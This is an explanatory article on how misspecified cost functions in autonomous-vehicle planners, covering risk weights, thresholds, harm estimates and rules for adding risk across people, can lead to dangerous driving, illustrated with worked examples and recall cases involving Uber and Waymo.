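# Objective misspecification in autonomous-vehicle planning: how summed harm scores and cut-off thresholds can produce dangerous driving

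## How a planner chooses a manoeuvre by its score

Objective misspecification in autonomous-vehicle planning is a difference between what a self-driving car's *planner* ranks highest and what its designers or the public want from it. The planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It compares possible manoeuvres by a number, the *score*, and the car drives whichever manoeuvre scores best. People decide how the score expresses a possible injury as a number, how heavily delay can count against that injury, where to set limits and what to leave out. If they get one of these wrong, the car can drive dangerously even when the planner works exactly as they built it.

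Suppose a car is following a cyclist along a two-lane road while another car approaches from the opposite direction. The first car can overtake now or stay behind the cyclist until the oncoming car has passed. Its planner chooses between these options by arithmetic, which requires some preparation.

### The planning cycle

Perception software first turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software then estimates where each object will go. In a modular system, which divides the driving task among separate programs, the planner receives these predictions along with a map and the car's location, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes. The planner then finds a *trajectory*, a path with the car's speeds over time. Some systems choose the general manoeuvre (follow, overtake,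 change lanes) before this stage, but in the cyclist case the planner chooses it by comparing trajectories.

The planner next generates candidate trajectories, and the number varies considerably between designs. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses a planner with three possible accelerations and five turning rates, which give 15 possible actions at each step. A two-second plan has four steps, but the first repeats the car's most recent action, which leaves 15³ = 3,375 trajectories. An 18-core computer could score them all in under a quarter of a second. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines with a learned one, generates only 15 candidates. It pairs five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three paths, one along the lane's centreline and one a metre to either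 side. It forecasts other road users' motion by assuming that they keep their present velocity.

Then comes the choice itself, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) states in one line:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} s(\tau, o)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of candidates, $o$ is the current sensor data, $s$ is the score, and $\tau^*$ is the highest-scoring candidate, which the car drives.

The car follows only the start of the winning trajectory before the planner chooses again. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that executes one time step of the winning trajectory and then starts again with new candidates. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that another planner, FrenetiX, computes a new trajectory at every control cycle, even when the old one would do. Replanning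 lets the car respond to surprises, such as a swerve by the cyclist, but it does not correct a bad score. If the formula wrongly ranks overtaking first, the next cycle will repeat the error because it applies the same formula.

### Cost, reward and utility

The line above maximises a score. Many planners instead minimise a *cost*, which is equivalent because the trajectory with the lowest cost also has the highest value of minus the cost. Le Large and colleagues define their cost as the score with its sign reversed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) notes that several fields have different names for the same idea. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, call it *reward*. Specialists in motion planning and control engineering use cost, which is reward times −1, and utility theorists use *utility*.

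Reward usually belongs to one time step. The total for a whole drive, its return, is the sum of the rewards along the way:

$$G = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ the action and $s_{t+1}$ the situation that follows. A *policy* is a learned rule that maps each situation to an action, and engineers rate a policy by the return it earns on average. So the same kind of formula can rank a three-second swerve or an entire way of driving.

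Planners also differ in when they use the score. Mosaic computes its score in the car at every step, and an engineer can look up afterwards which candidate was chosen and why. In reinforcement learning, the reward shapes the policy during training, and the finished policy can drive without computing it. An error in the reward then remains only as a tendency in the policy's behaviour. This makes the error harder to trace because, as Le Large and colleagues note of learned planners in general, nobody can read the decision process directly.

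Some planners combine the two. The quality of a trajectory depends on where other road users will be in a few seconds, which cannot be known in advance. Some developers therefore train a neural network to estimate each candidate's score from current sensor data, and the car drives the one with the best estimated score. *CLOVER* (2026) is one such planner.

### Weights, thresholds and gates

Back to the cyclist, now with numbers. They are invented and far above real risks, to keep the arithmetic readable. Overtaking puts a risk of 0.02 on the cyclist. *Risk* means the probability of a collision multiplied by its *severity*, that is, how bad the collision would be if it happened. (On a severity scale from 0 to 1, a 4% chance of a collision of severity 0.5 would give 0.02.) Staying behind adds no risk but costs 0.008 in delay. A *weight* sets how much one term counts against the others, so the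 cost of a trajectory is

$$C = w \times \text{risk} + \text{delay}$$

| Risk weight *w* | Cost of overtaking | Cost of staying behind | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sum) | 0.020 | 0.008 | stays behind |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.008 | overtakes |

The road situation is the same in both rows, with the cyclist equally exposed and the oncoming car equally far away, and the planner calculates correctly each time. Its choice changes at a risk weight of 0.4. Below that, the planner treats avoiding this much delay as worth this much danger to somebody else. Only the ratio of the risk weight to the delay weight matters, so halving both would leave every decision unchanged.

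Real scores have more terms and no obviously right weights. Geisslinger and colleagues add up terms for risk, comfort and mobility (getting there quickly), and leave the weights for society to agree on. *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, gives human-likeness a weight of 0.5, progress 0.3 and comfort 0.2. Its developers describe these weights as a sensible operating point, not the single best choice, and shifting the emphasis to progress reversed the ranking of two closely matched versions of a planner. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model adjusts the weights to suit a scenario or a user's request, using whole numbers from 0, which removes a term, to 10.

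A *threshold* is a fixed value at which the score's treatment of a quantity changes abruptly. Geisslinger and colleagues use one for risk. Their planner sets aside every trajectory above a maximum acceptable risk as long as a valid alternative exists. They illustrate this with a car that may not overtake cyclists because the risk is too high. If the limit is 0.01, the car in the example stays behind whatever the risk weight, since overtaking has a risk of 0.02. If the limit is raised to 0.03, the choice depends on the weight again. If no valid trajectory is left, their planner drops comfort and mobility from the sum and minimises the risk cost alone.

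A *gate* is a pass-or-fail factor that multiplies the whole score, so that a failure can reduce it to zero. Mosaic's score has gates, weights and a threshold together:

$$S = S_{\text{coll}} \cdot S_{\text{driv}} \cdot S_{\text{dir}} \cdot G_{\text{prog}} \cdot \frac{5\,S_{\text{prog}} + 7\,S_{\text{ttc}} + 2\,S_{\text{comf}}}{14}$$

The first three factors stand for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving against the traffic. If any of them is zero, the whole score is zero, regardless of progress or comfort. The fourth factor, $G_{\text{prog}}$, falls below 1 once the car covers less than a fifth of the distance expected at its current speed, which penalises standing still. The fraction is a weighted average of progress, time to collision (how soon the car would hit something if it kept its present velocity) and comfort.

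The collision factor falls gradually as the overlap between the car and the object grows, rather than acting as a strict gate, so a grazing contact still scores close to 1. Le Large and colleagues can use such a lenient factor partly because a separate check has already removed any candidate with an at-fault collision predicted within two seconds. Both the factor and the check depend on the forecast. If the forecast has the cyclist continuing straight at constant speed, neither will penalise an overtake that becomes dangerous only when the cyclist swerves.

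### Misspecification and other faults

That last case is at least partly a problem other than misspecification. A car can also drive badly because it perceives its surroundings incorrectly, predicts incorrectly what will happen, or fails to find the best-scoring trajectory. Each of these errors can occur in the cyclist example even when the risk weight is 1, a value that does not itself cause dangerous driving.

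If the perception software fails to detect the cyclist, the planner computes almost no risk for overtaking, and the car pulls out. If the software detects the cyclist but the prediction software wrongly predicts that the cyclist will hold a steady line, the computed risk might be 0.002 when the true figure is 0.02. Overtaking then has the lower score, 0.002 against 0.008 for staying behind, so the car again pulls out. If the planner never generates a trajectory that stays behind the cyclist, it chooses overtaking because it has no alternative to compare.

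The planner with 3,375 candidates has no braking action stronger than 2 metres per second squared, whereas Mosaic's emergency stop brakes at 8. That planner therefore cannot choose a hard stop, however well its cost function rates one. *Waypoints Matter* (2026), a study of how to generate candidates, gives 70% of the weight in its quality measure to producing any valid trajectory at all, on the grounds that a generator that often produces none is unsafe however good its other candidates are.

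Objective misspecification is the fault that can remain when all of this works. The planner has the right risk, 0.02, and both trajectories to compare, but the car overtakes because somebody set the weight to 0.2. A practical test is to imagine the same planner with perfect sensors, a perfect forecast and every feasible trajectory among its candidates. If the car would still make the dangerous choice, the score is at fault, and better sensors or faster search will not help. Knox and colleagues make the same point about search in general, writing that a perfect optimiser is "only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing".

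When a neural network estimates the score, picking the candidate with the highest estimate tends to favour manoeuvres that the network overrates. *CLOVER* warns that direct maximisation can exploit such errors. The written score may be fine in that case, but the car is in effect driving by the network's estimate of it.

Road incidents seldom fall neatly into these categories. On 18 March 2018 a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. Perception and prediction both failed, but Uber had also chosen to restrict braking. With 1.2 seconds to go, the system determined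 that a collision was imminent and that it could not brake hard enough to avoid it, and Uber's design ruled out emergency braking that would only make a crash less severe. IEEE Spectrum, in *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, also reported a feature named "action suppression", which delayed planned braking for one second to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. These rules were not terms in a known score, but they reflect a similar judgement about the value of hard braking. The NTSB named the human operator, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause, and listed failings in the company's risk assessment among the contributing factors.

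In May 2024 a car with no passengers, operated by Alphabet's self-driving company Waymo, hit a wooden utility pole at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision: the map lacked a hard road edge by the pole, the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", the pole stood in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided. A damage score sounds like an estimate of severity, which belongs to the objective, but here the perception system supplied it.

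According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. This description rules out a simple failure to notice the water, but a badly set weight or a misjudged depth would explain it equally well.

Of these filings, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) comes closest to naming a fault of priorities. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to software that was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both. The first cause looks like misspecification and the second is a perception fault, but Waymo did not say how much each contributed. Its new software addresses both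 by recognising construction zones better and giving them more priority over other hazards, and it slows the car when it may be in one. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, November 2026) reported that California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after a series of entries into construction zones, and that the company had filed a further recall over closed lanes and was still working on a fix.

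## How the harm of a possible collision is estimated

In the cyclist example, the risk of overtaking was given as 0.02. A real planner has to compute the risk of every candidate trajectory from little more than predicted positions, speeds and masses. If that estimate is wrong, the score will be wrong too, however carefully the weights are chosen. Other researchers have reused parts of the step-by-step estimate by Geisslinger and colleagues, who define risk as $R = p \cdot H$. Here $p$ is the collision probability and $H$ is the severity of the harm, from 0 for a collision that hurts nobody to 1 for the greatest possible harm.

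### How likely a collision is

To estimate the collision probability $p$, the planner uses a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around it at every future moment. The planner compares the car's planned position with that spread and computes the probability that the car and the other road user touch, allowing for the shapes of both. Geisslinger and colleagues include only the uncertainty of the forecast in $p$, not errors in locating the road user or in the car's steering. If the sensors misplace a cyclist by half a metre, the planner therefore computes a precise but wrong probability.

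*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the same harm formula to train a policy by reinforcement learning, but with a $p$ that takes less computation. The software first checks whether the two road users' outlines would overlap if both kept to their most likely paths. If not, $p$ is zero, so passing a cyclist with ten centimetres to spare counts as no riskier than passing with two metres. If the outlines do overlap, $p$ reduces to $e^{-D^2/2}$, where $D$ is the distance between the two centres divided by the uncertainty of the forecast.

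This formula can badly underestimate the chance of a glancing contact. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, are forecast to pass side by side with their centres 1.5 metres apart, and the sideways standard deviation of the forecast is 0.3 metres. The predicted outlines overlap by 30 centimetres, and the chance of contact is about 84%. But $D$ is 5, so the formula gives roughly four in a million. For pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin also replaced the forecast with the recorded future path plus random noise, so the costs used in training never reflected a seriously wrong forecast of where they would go.

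### How hard the impact is

Harm depends mainly on the *change of velocity*, written $\Delta v$, that a road user undergoes in the crash. When A collides with B, Geisslinger and colleagues calculate A's from $u$, the speed of one road user relative to the other:

$$u = \sqrt{v_A^2 - 2\,v_A v_B \cos\alpha + v_B^2}, \qquad \Delta v_A = u\,\frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Here $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed and $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions of travel. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) derives the same fraction from the conservation of momentum, assuming the two colliding objects stick together on impact.

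If a 1,500 kg car hits a parked car of equal mass at 50 km/h, $u$ is 50 and the fraction is one half, so each car's velocity changes by 25 km/h. Other collisions at the same speed divide the change very differently:

| A 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits | Its own Δv (km/h) | Δv of the other (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| a parked car of equal mass | 25 | 25 |
| an equal car head-on, also at 50 km/h | 50 | 50 |
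| the back of an equal car moving at 30 km/h | 10 | 10 |
| a stationary 15-tonne truck | 45.5 | 4.5 |
| a stationary cyclist, 90 kg with bicycle | 2.8 | 47.2 |

A logistic (S-shaped) curve then converts the change of velocity into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, a database of US crashes, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. $H$ is the probability of an injury of grade 3 (serious) or higher on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades a person's worst injury. The coefficient $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The researchers made these areas symmetrical to reduce a bias in the records against front-seat passengers, which presumably arose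 because every crashed car had a driver but many had no front-seat passenger.

Their article does not give the coefficients, so the values used here, $c_0 = 6$, $c_1 = 0.1$ per km/h and $c_{\text{area}} = 0$, are invented. A change of 25 km/h then gives a harm of 0.03, and 50 km/h gives 0.27. Doubling the change of velocity multiplies the harm by about nine. If harm were proportional to the change of velocity, the head-on crash would score only twice as high as the crash with the parked car.

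The area coefficient shifts the whole curve, so a hit in the side multiplies the odds of serious injury by the same factor at every speed. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) instead uses separate curves for frontal and rear-end crashes, which can also differ in steepness. Above a speed change of 85 km/h, one of these curves gives a probability of at least minor injury that is too low to be consistent with the curves for worse injuries, since anyone with a serious injury also counts as having at least a minor one. The paper therefore uses that curve only up to 85 km/h.

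### What the model excludes on purpose

Geisslinger and colleagues leave property damage out of $H$ because personal injury must clearly take priority. They also leave out age, sex and measures of quality of life, as ethics committees and the law in many countries demand. The estimated harm from a given impact is therefore the same for a frail person as for a robust one. Few people would want a planner that aimed for the robust person, so the loss of accuracy seems worth accepting.

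They also decline to decide whether death is worse than an injury that limits somebody for life, so the curve groups together everything from grade 3 upwards. Once a serious injury is nearly certain, $H$ can barely rise any further. With the invented coefficients, braking that cut the change of velocity from 130 to 100 km/h would lower the estimated harm by less than 2%, although it could well determine whether somebody survives. A small penalty for discomfort or delay could outweigh that reduction.

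### One number for a whole trajectory

The planner now has a risk for each future moment and needs a single figure for each trajectory. Geisslinger and colleagues take the highest:

$$R_{\text{traj}} = \max_t \, p_t H_t$$

The risks of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments are not independent, so adding them could count one possible crash many times. Taking the maximum risk avoids this but ignores how long the risk lasts. A pass that stays at a risk of 0.009 for ten time steps ranks as safer than one that reaches 0.010 for a single step.

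Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, add up the risks over the planning horizon instead of taking the maximum, and allow later moments to count for less. This can err in the opposite direction. Suppose that following the cyclist carries a risk of 0.0005 at each of 40 steps, and overtaking carries a risk of 0.010 at one step and almost none at the others. Without a discount, the sums are 0.020 and about 0.010, so the car overtakes, whereas using the maximum would keep it behind the cyclist. The better rule depends on the source of the danger. If the only doubt is whether the cyclist rides half a metre further left than predicted, that doubt is the same at every step, so the maximum is about right. If the cyclist might hit a pothole at any moment, each step brings a new danger, and the sum is a better guide.

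Simulations have so far provided little evidence on whether such estimates are accurate. Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk, using 2,000 simulated scenarios. Their planner imposed clearly lower peak risks on other road users, but the crashes that occurred caused those people similar total harm under both planners. They attribute this mismatch between risk and harm to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The harm figures were also calculated with the harm formula, so the comparison could not show whether $H$ matches real injuries.

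### Which part of the car takes the impact

Being hit in the door is usually worse than being hit in the boot at the same speed. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, build this into the severity itself. They cover each vehicle with three overlapping circles, for front, middle and rear, and give each of the nine possible pairs its own severity:

$$s = \frac{w}{2}\,M\,q \qquad \text{with} \qquad M = \frac{m_e m_o}{m_e + m_o}$$

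Here $e$ marks the automated car, $o$ marks the other road user, $M$ is the mass term, and the speed term $q$ depends on the type of crash. For a head-on crash, $q$ is $v_e^2 + v_o^2$. It is $v_e^2$ when the automated car hits the other's side and $v_e^2 - v_o^2$ when it runs into the other's rear. If the other road user hits the automated car's side or rear instead, $e$ and $o$ swap places in these formulas. The weights $w$ are set by hand to 20 when a front hits a middle, 5 when two fronts collide, and 1 for everything else. The result is a weighted energy, so unlike $H$ it has no upper limit.

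In their tests, a car strikes a stationary one from the side at 50 km/h. The peak risk is 121,000 for a hit at the driver's door, 107,000 at the front and 69,000 at the rear. (They give the drop from front to rear as 64%, but it is about 36% by these figures.) The order is sensible, but a weight 20 times as high less than doubles the risk, probably partly because the method averages the severities whenever several circles overlap. The tests also assume a standard deviation of 1.5 radians, about 86°, in the other car's heading, so almost any part of that car could make contact first.

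The treatment of speed is a more serious simplification. The energy that a crash can release depends on the square of the closing speed. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' head-on test, the cars travel at 15 and 5 metres per second, so the closing speed is 20 and its square is 400, but the formula uses 250. In the rear-end test, the cars travel at the same two speeds, so the closing speed is 10 and its square is 100, but the formula uses 200. The head-on value should be four times the rear-end value, but in the formula it is only a quarter larger. The formula's weights should restore some of the difference, yet the peak risks are 330,000 for the head-on crash and 310,000 for the rear-end crash. Tolksdorf and colleagues explain that their simulated cars pass through each other, so a rear-end crash later also produces a front-to-front overlap, and they suggest limiting the estimate to a short interval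 before contact. A planner that took the maximum over the full horizon would treat the two crashes as nearly equal, although by the change-of-velocity formula the head-on crash is twice as violent, at 36 km/h for each car against 18.

The energy formula can rate hitting a cyclist as less severe than hitting a car. With equal weights, a 1,500 kg car that hits a 90 kg cyclist gets about a ninth of the severity it would get for hitting a parked car at the same speed, because the mass term shrinks when one party is lighter. A planner that had to choose between the two would steer towards the cyclist. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested only cars of equal mass, and their method accepts other severity functions, so the flaw is in their example formula and not in the method. With that formula, collisions with cyclists would need a weight of about nine just to make the two severities equal.

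In their planning paper, Tolksdorf and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier planner, apparently that of Geisslinger and colleagues judging by their description, for ignoring that the same crash can be much worse for one party than the other. This is not quite fair, because the earlier formula gives each party its own change of velocity, which in the table above is 47 km/h for the cyclist and 3 km/h for the car. In their own experiment, Tolksdorf and colleagues used the energy formula, whose mass term is identical for both parties, and kept the speeds similar from both points of view. The differences in risk they found therefore come mostly from how well each road user can predict the other, and much less from who would be hurt more.

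*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also uses the change of velocity, but counts only the part of the closing velocity that is perpendicular to the surfaces in contact, and adds a factor for rebound. The paper uses this formula to grade the crashes of trained policies, not to plan. If a car scrapes along an equally heavy parked car at 50 km/h and an angle of 10°, the formula gives about 4 km/h without rebound. The formula of Geisslinger and colleagues gives 25 km/h, corrected only by the area coefficient, so a planner using it might brake or swerve too hard to avoid a scrape. The perpendicular version is more realistic for collisions between cars, but a light brush can throw a cyclist under the wheels, and neither formula covers the fall.

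### The pole in Phoenix

A damage estimate also played a part in a real crash. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over, which damaged the car but hurt nobody. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions. The two that matter most here are the low damage score and the road edge missing from the map.

A pole does not move, so if it stands in the car's intended path, $p$ is close to 1 and the risk depends almost entirely on the severity. The filing does not describe how the planner used the damage score, but suppose, as an illustration, that it worked like $H$ and was 0.005. The risk would then be about 0.005, the same as for a 1-in-200 chance of the worst possible collision. That is below the 0.008 penalty for waiting in the cyclist example, so hitting the pole would score better than waiting. Using a damage score is reasonable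 in itself, because a car should not brake hard for a plastic bag.

Waymo's account suggests that the planner received a wrong input. All four conditions had to hold, so with a higher damage score the car would presumably have avoided the pole, and the planner may have handled the score as intended. But a camera cannot measure damage the way it measures position, so somebody had to decide what counts as low damage and how the software should recognise it. If those decisions made poles look harmless, the objective was wrong too, even though the score came from the perception system. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so the filing does not show whether this was the case.

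A harm score that counts only injuries to people would not have prevented the Phoenix crash, since a slow collision between an empty car and a pole injures nobody. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner has a separate safeguard against this, because it searches for collision-free trajectories before it takes harm into account. A hard road edge on the map could have provided similar protection in the Phoenix alley. By 3 June Waymo had updated the software to respond better to poles, and by 6 June every affected car was using a map with hard edges added near poles. With both changes, a low damage score alone should no longer lead to such a crash.

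## What goes wrong when harms are added across people

When a car drives between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right, moving right gives its passengers more room beside the truck but puts the cyclist at greater risk, and moving left does the opposite. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses this example to introduce the distribution of risk. A harm estimate gives a separate risk for each person on each trajectory, but the planner needs a single number per trajectory, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the risks.

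### The plain sum

The simplest rule is to add the risks:

$$R_{\text{total}} = \sum_i p_i H_i$$

There is a good case for adding harms across people. Since $H$ is the probability of serious injury in a collision, $p_i H_i$ is the probability of serious injury to person $i$, and the sum is the expected number of people seriously injured. This holds even if the risks depend on one another. If the estimates are right, a fleet that always chooses the lowest sum will seriously injure the fewest people in the long run. The sum also counts everybody equally, inside or outside the car, and a bystander in no danger adds nothing to it. Geisslinger reports that most road users in earlier studies favoured minimising the overall risk.

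But the sum doesn't reflect who bears the risk. A risk of 0.02 to one person and none to another has the same total as 0.01 to each. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. If one policy harms people at random and the other harms only poor African-Americans, most people would judge the two very differently, even though their sums are equal. A fleet could produce a similar pattern if thousands of its small trade-offs all went against cyclists.

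### Harm measured against a default

Before adding anything up, Beckers and colleagues change what counts as harm. They measure it as a shortfall from a *default*, a level of well-being that depends on the context. For one person and one alternative action, the harm is

$$\text{harm} = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(d, u') - u\bigr)$$

where $u$ is how well the person actually fares, $u'$ is how well the person would have fared under the alternative, and $d$ is the default. The harm counts only if the action caused the worse outcome. If there are several alternatives, the largest difference counts.

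Their companion paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), describes a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway and will hit it within 8 seconds. An alert would give the self-driving car's driver, Bob, 10 seconds to respond, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries. Bob says that with an alert he could have swerved around the stationary car unhurt.

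Suppose, using invented values, that being unhurt is worth 1, the fence injury 0.7 and the collision 0.2, with a default of 1. Compared with doing nothing, the car caused Bob no harm, because the collision (0.2) would have been worse than the fence injury (0.7). Compared with his swerve, which would have left him unhurt, it caused a harm of 0.3. Whether the car harmed Bob therefore depends on whether the swerve was possible, and a planner can't determine that if it never evaluates the manoeuvre.

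A default can also avoid a notorious result of adding up welfare. Five hospital patients each need a different organ, and Billy, a healthy passer-by, has all five. Maximising total welfare would mean killing Billy to save them. Beckers and colleagues set the default to everyone staying in their current state of health, so taking Billy's organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Thompson had proposed a related measure that uses an action, doing nothing, as its default. They apply it to a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. 80% of patients survive under either treatment, but doctors prefer Treatment 1. Compared with doing nothing, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, those it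 kills who would have recovered untreated.

Beckers and colleagues object that a hospital treating nobody would then harm nobody. They compare each treatment with all the alternatives and take a cure as the default, which gives harm rates of 16% and 20%. Their objection matters for cars because the most natural way for a car to "do nothing" is to hold its speed and direction. If that were the default, a car that failed to brake for a pedestrian would have harmed no one.

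The objection is weaker against the full decision rule of Richens and colleagues, which maximises expected welfare minus $\lambda$ times the harm. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, leaving patients untreated scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$. Leaving patients untreated therefore scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above 3.

Beckers and colleagues also seem to rely on a harmless kind of inaction. They count the hospital as harming nobody when it spares Billy and lets five people die whom it could have saved. One could reconcile the two cases by saying that patients may expect treatment but not somebody else's heart. That moral judgement enters the calculation through the default. In the companion paper, Beckers and colleagues describe the room for disagreement about the default as a feature. For a planner, however, an engineer would have to choose a default before the car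 drives.

### Headaches against a death

Even with a sensible measure of harm for each person, adding the harms together can go wrong when many small ones are compared with one large one. Beckers and colleagues take up a problem from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who compares three events. In A, one person dies prematurely. In B, five million people have a moderate headache. In C, five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Norcross argues that most people find A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, so their ranking is circular.

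A plain sum cannot rank A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, so it has to contradict one of these judgements. C amounts to five expected deaths, which makes it worse than A. A is worse than B only if a headache counts for less than one five-millionth of a death, and B is worse than C only if it counts for more than one millionth, so no value satisfies both conditions. If a headache counts for anything at all, enough headaches will outweigh a death.

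Suppose a planner assigned a harm of 0.008 to the delay of each driver stuck behind the cyclist. Three drivers' delays would add up to 0.024, more than the cyclist's risk of 0.02, so the car would overtake. A default could prevent this by treating a wait of a few seconds as something drivers have to expect. The wait would then not count as a shortfall, and the sum would be zero for any number of drivers.

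Beckers and colleagues answer the puzzle about the circle with *probability weighting*, an idea from decision theory in which a function $w(p)$ replaces each probability $p$. They point out that Norcross uses two different stories for C. The five million people are driving to a shop for medicine when he compares C with the headaches, but poisonous gas threatens a city when he compares it with the single death. People treat the familiar risk of driving as almost zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas. The two versions of C therefore have different weighted harms, and the rankings no longer form a circle.

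This is a plausible account of how people judge, but a poor reason to build $w$ into a planner, since both stories involve five expected deaths. Beckers and colleagues themselves cite Gerd Gigerenzer's observation that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These travellers presumably overweighted the chance of another attack, and more people died overall as a result. Beckers and colleagues leave it to policymakers to balance how people actually weigh probabilities against how they should.

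Weighting causes a further problem for planners because they divide a drive into many short decisions. If $w$ reduces a one-in-a-million risk to zero, a thousand manoeuvres that each carry that risk also count as zero, although their combined risk is about one in a thousand.

Weighting also doesn't reliably protect a lone victim. A policy that certainly harms one person and a policy that gives each of ten people a 10% chance of the same harm both have a plain sum of 1. If $w(0.1)$ is 0.05, the weighted sum for the second policy is 0.5, so spreading the risk looks better. If $w(0.1)$ is 0.15, that sum is 1.5, so harming one person for certain looks better. Hoda Heidari and colleagues, who proposed weighting for public policy, chose a function that overweights small probabilities, as in the second case. Yet psychologists have found that people are especially troubled when one person bears all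 the risk.

Beckers and colleagues suggest a separate penalty for concentrated harm. Policymakers list the groups that a policy should not single out, which can include every small set of people or even every individual. A policy's score is the sum of its harms, plus a fixed amount $\alpha$ if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average for everybody by more than $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is large, a policy that singles out none of these groups will beat one that singles out any of them. If every available policy singles out a listed group, they all receive the same penalty, and the sum of harms decides again.

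### Four terms for sharing out risk

Geisslinger and colleagues also wanted more than a sum, and they built their answer into a working planner. For $n$ road users with risks $R_i$ and possible harms $H_i$, the planner computes

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i, \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$$

$$J_M = \bigl(\max_i H_i\bigr)^{\gamma}, \qquad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

The first term, $J_B$, is the average risk. The equality term $J_E$ is the average difference between two people's risks. The worst-off term $J_M$ is the greatest harm that any road user could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1. Its inspiration is John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the people who are worst off. The responsibility term $J_R$ reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for the danger. In Geisslinger's dissertation the terms combine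 as

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

He argues for combining them because each of the first three can give a strange answer on its own. Each of his three examples is a choice between two options, with a collision probability and a harm for each of two people. The last column of the table, which is not from the dissertation, shows the sum of the three terms with equal weights and $\gamma = 1$.

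| Case and option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Average | Equality | Worst-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 50% × 1.0 | none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| 1B | 50% × 0.6 | 50% × 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 2A | 100% × 1.0 | 100% × 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 2B | 10% × 0.1 | none | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.115 |
| 3A | 100% × 0.6 | 100% × 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| 3B | 50% × 1.0 | 50% × 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.50 |

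In case 1, using the average alone would put all the risk on one person. In case 2, using the equality term alone would lead to certain, maximal harm for both people rather than a tiny risk to one of them. The combined cost avoids both mistakes. In case 3, the worst-off term alone favors option A, although Geisslinger suggests that many people would find B more intuitive. The combined cost also favors A, because A still has the lower total, and a higher $\gamma$ only widens the gap between the two totals.

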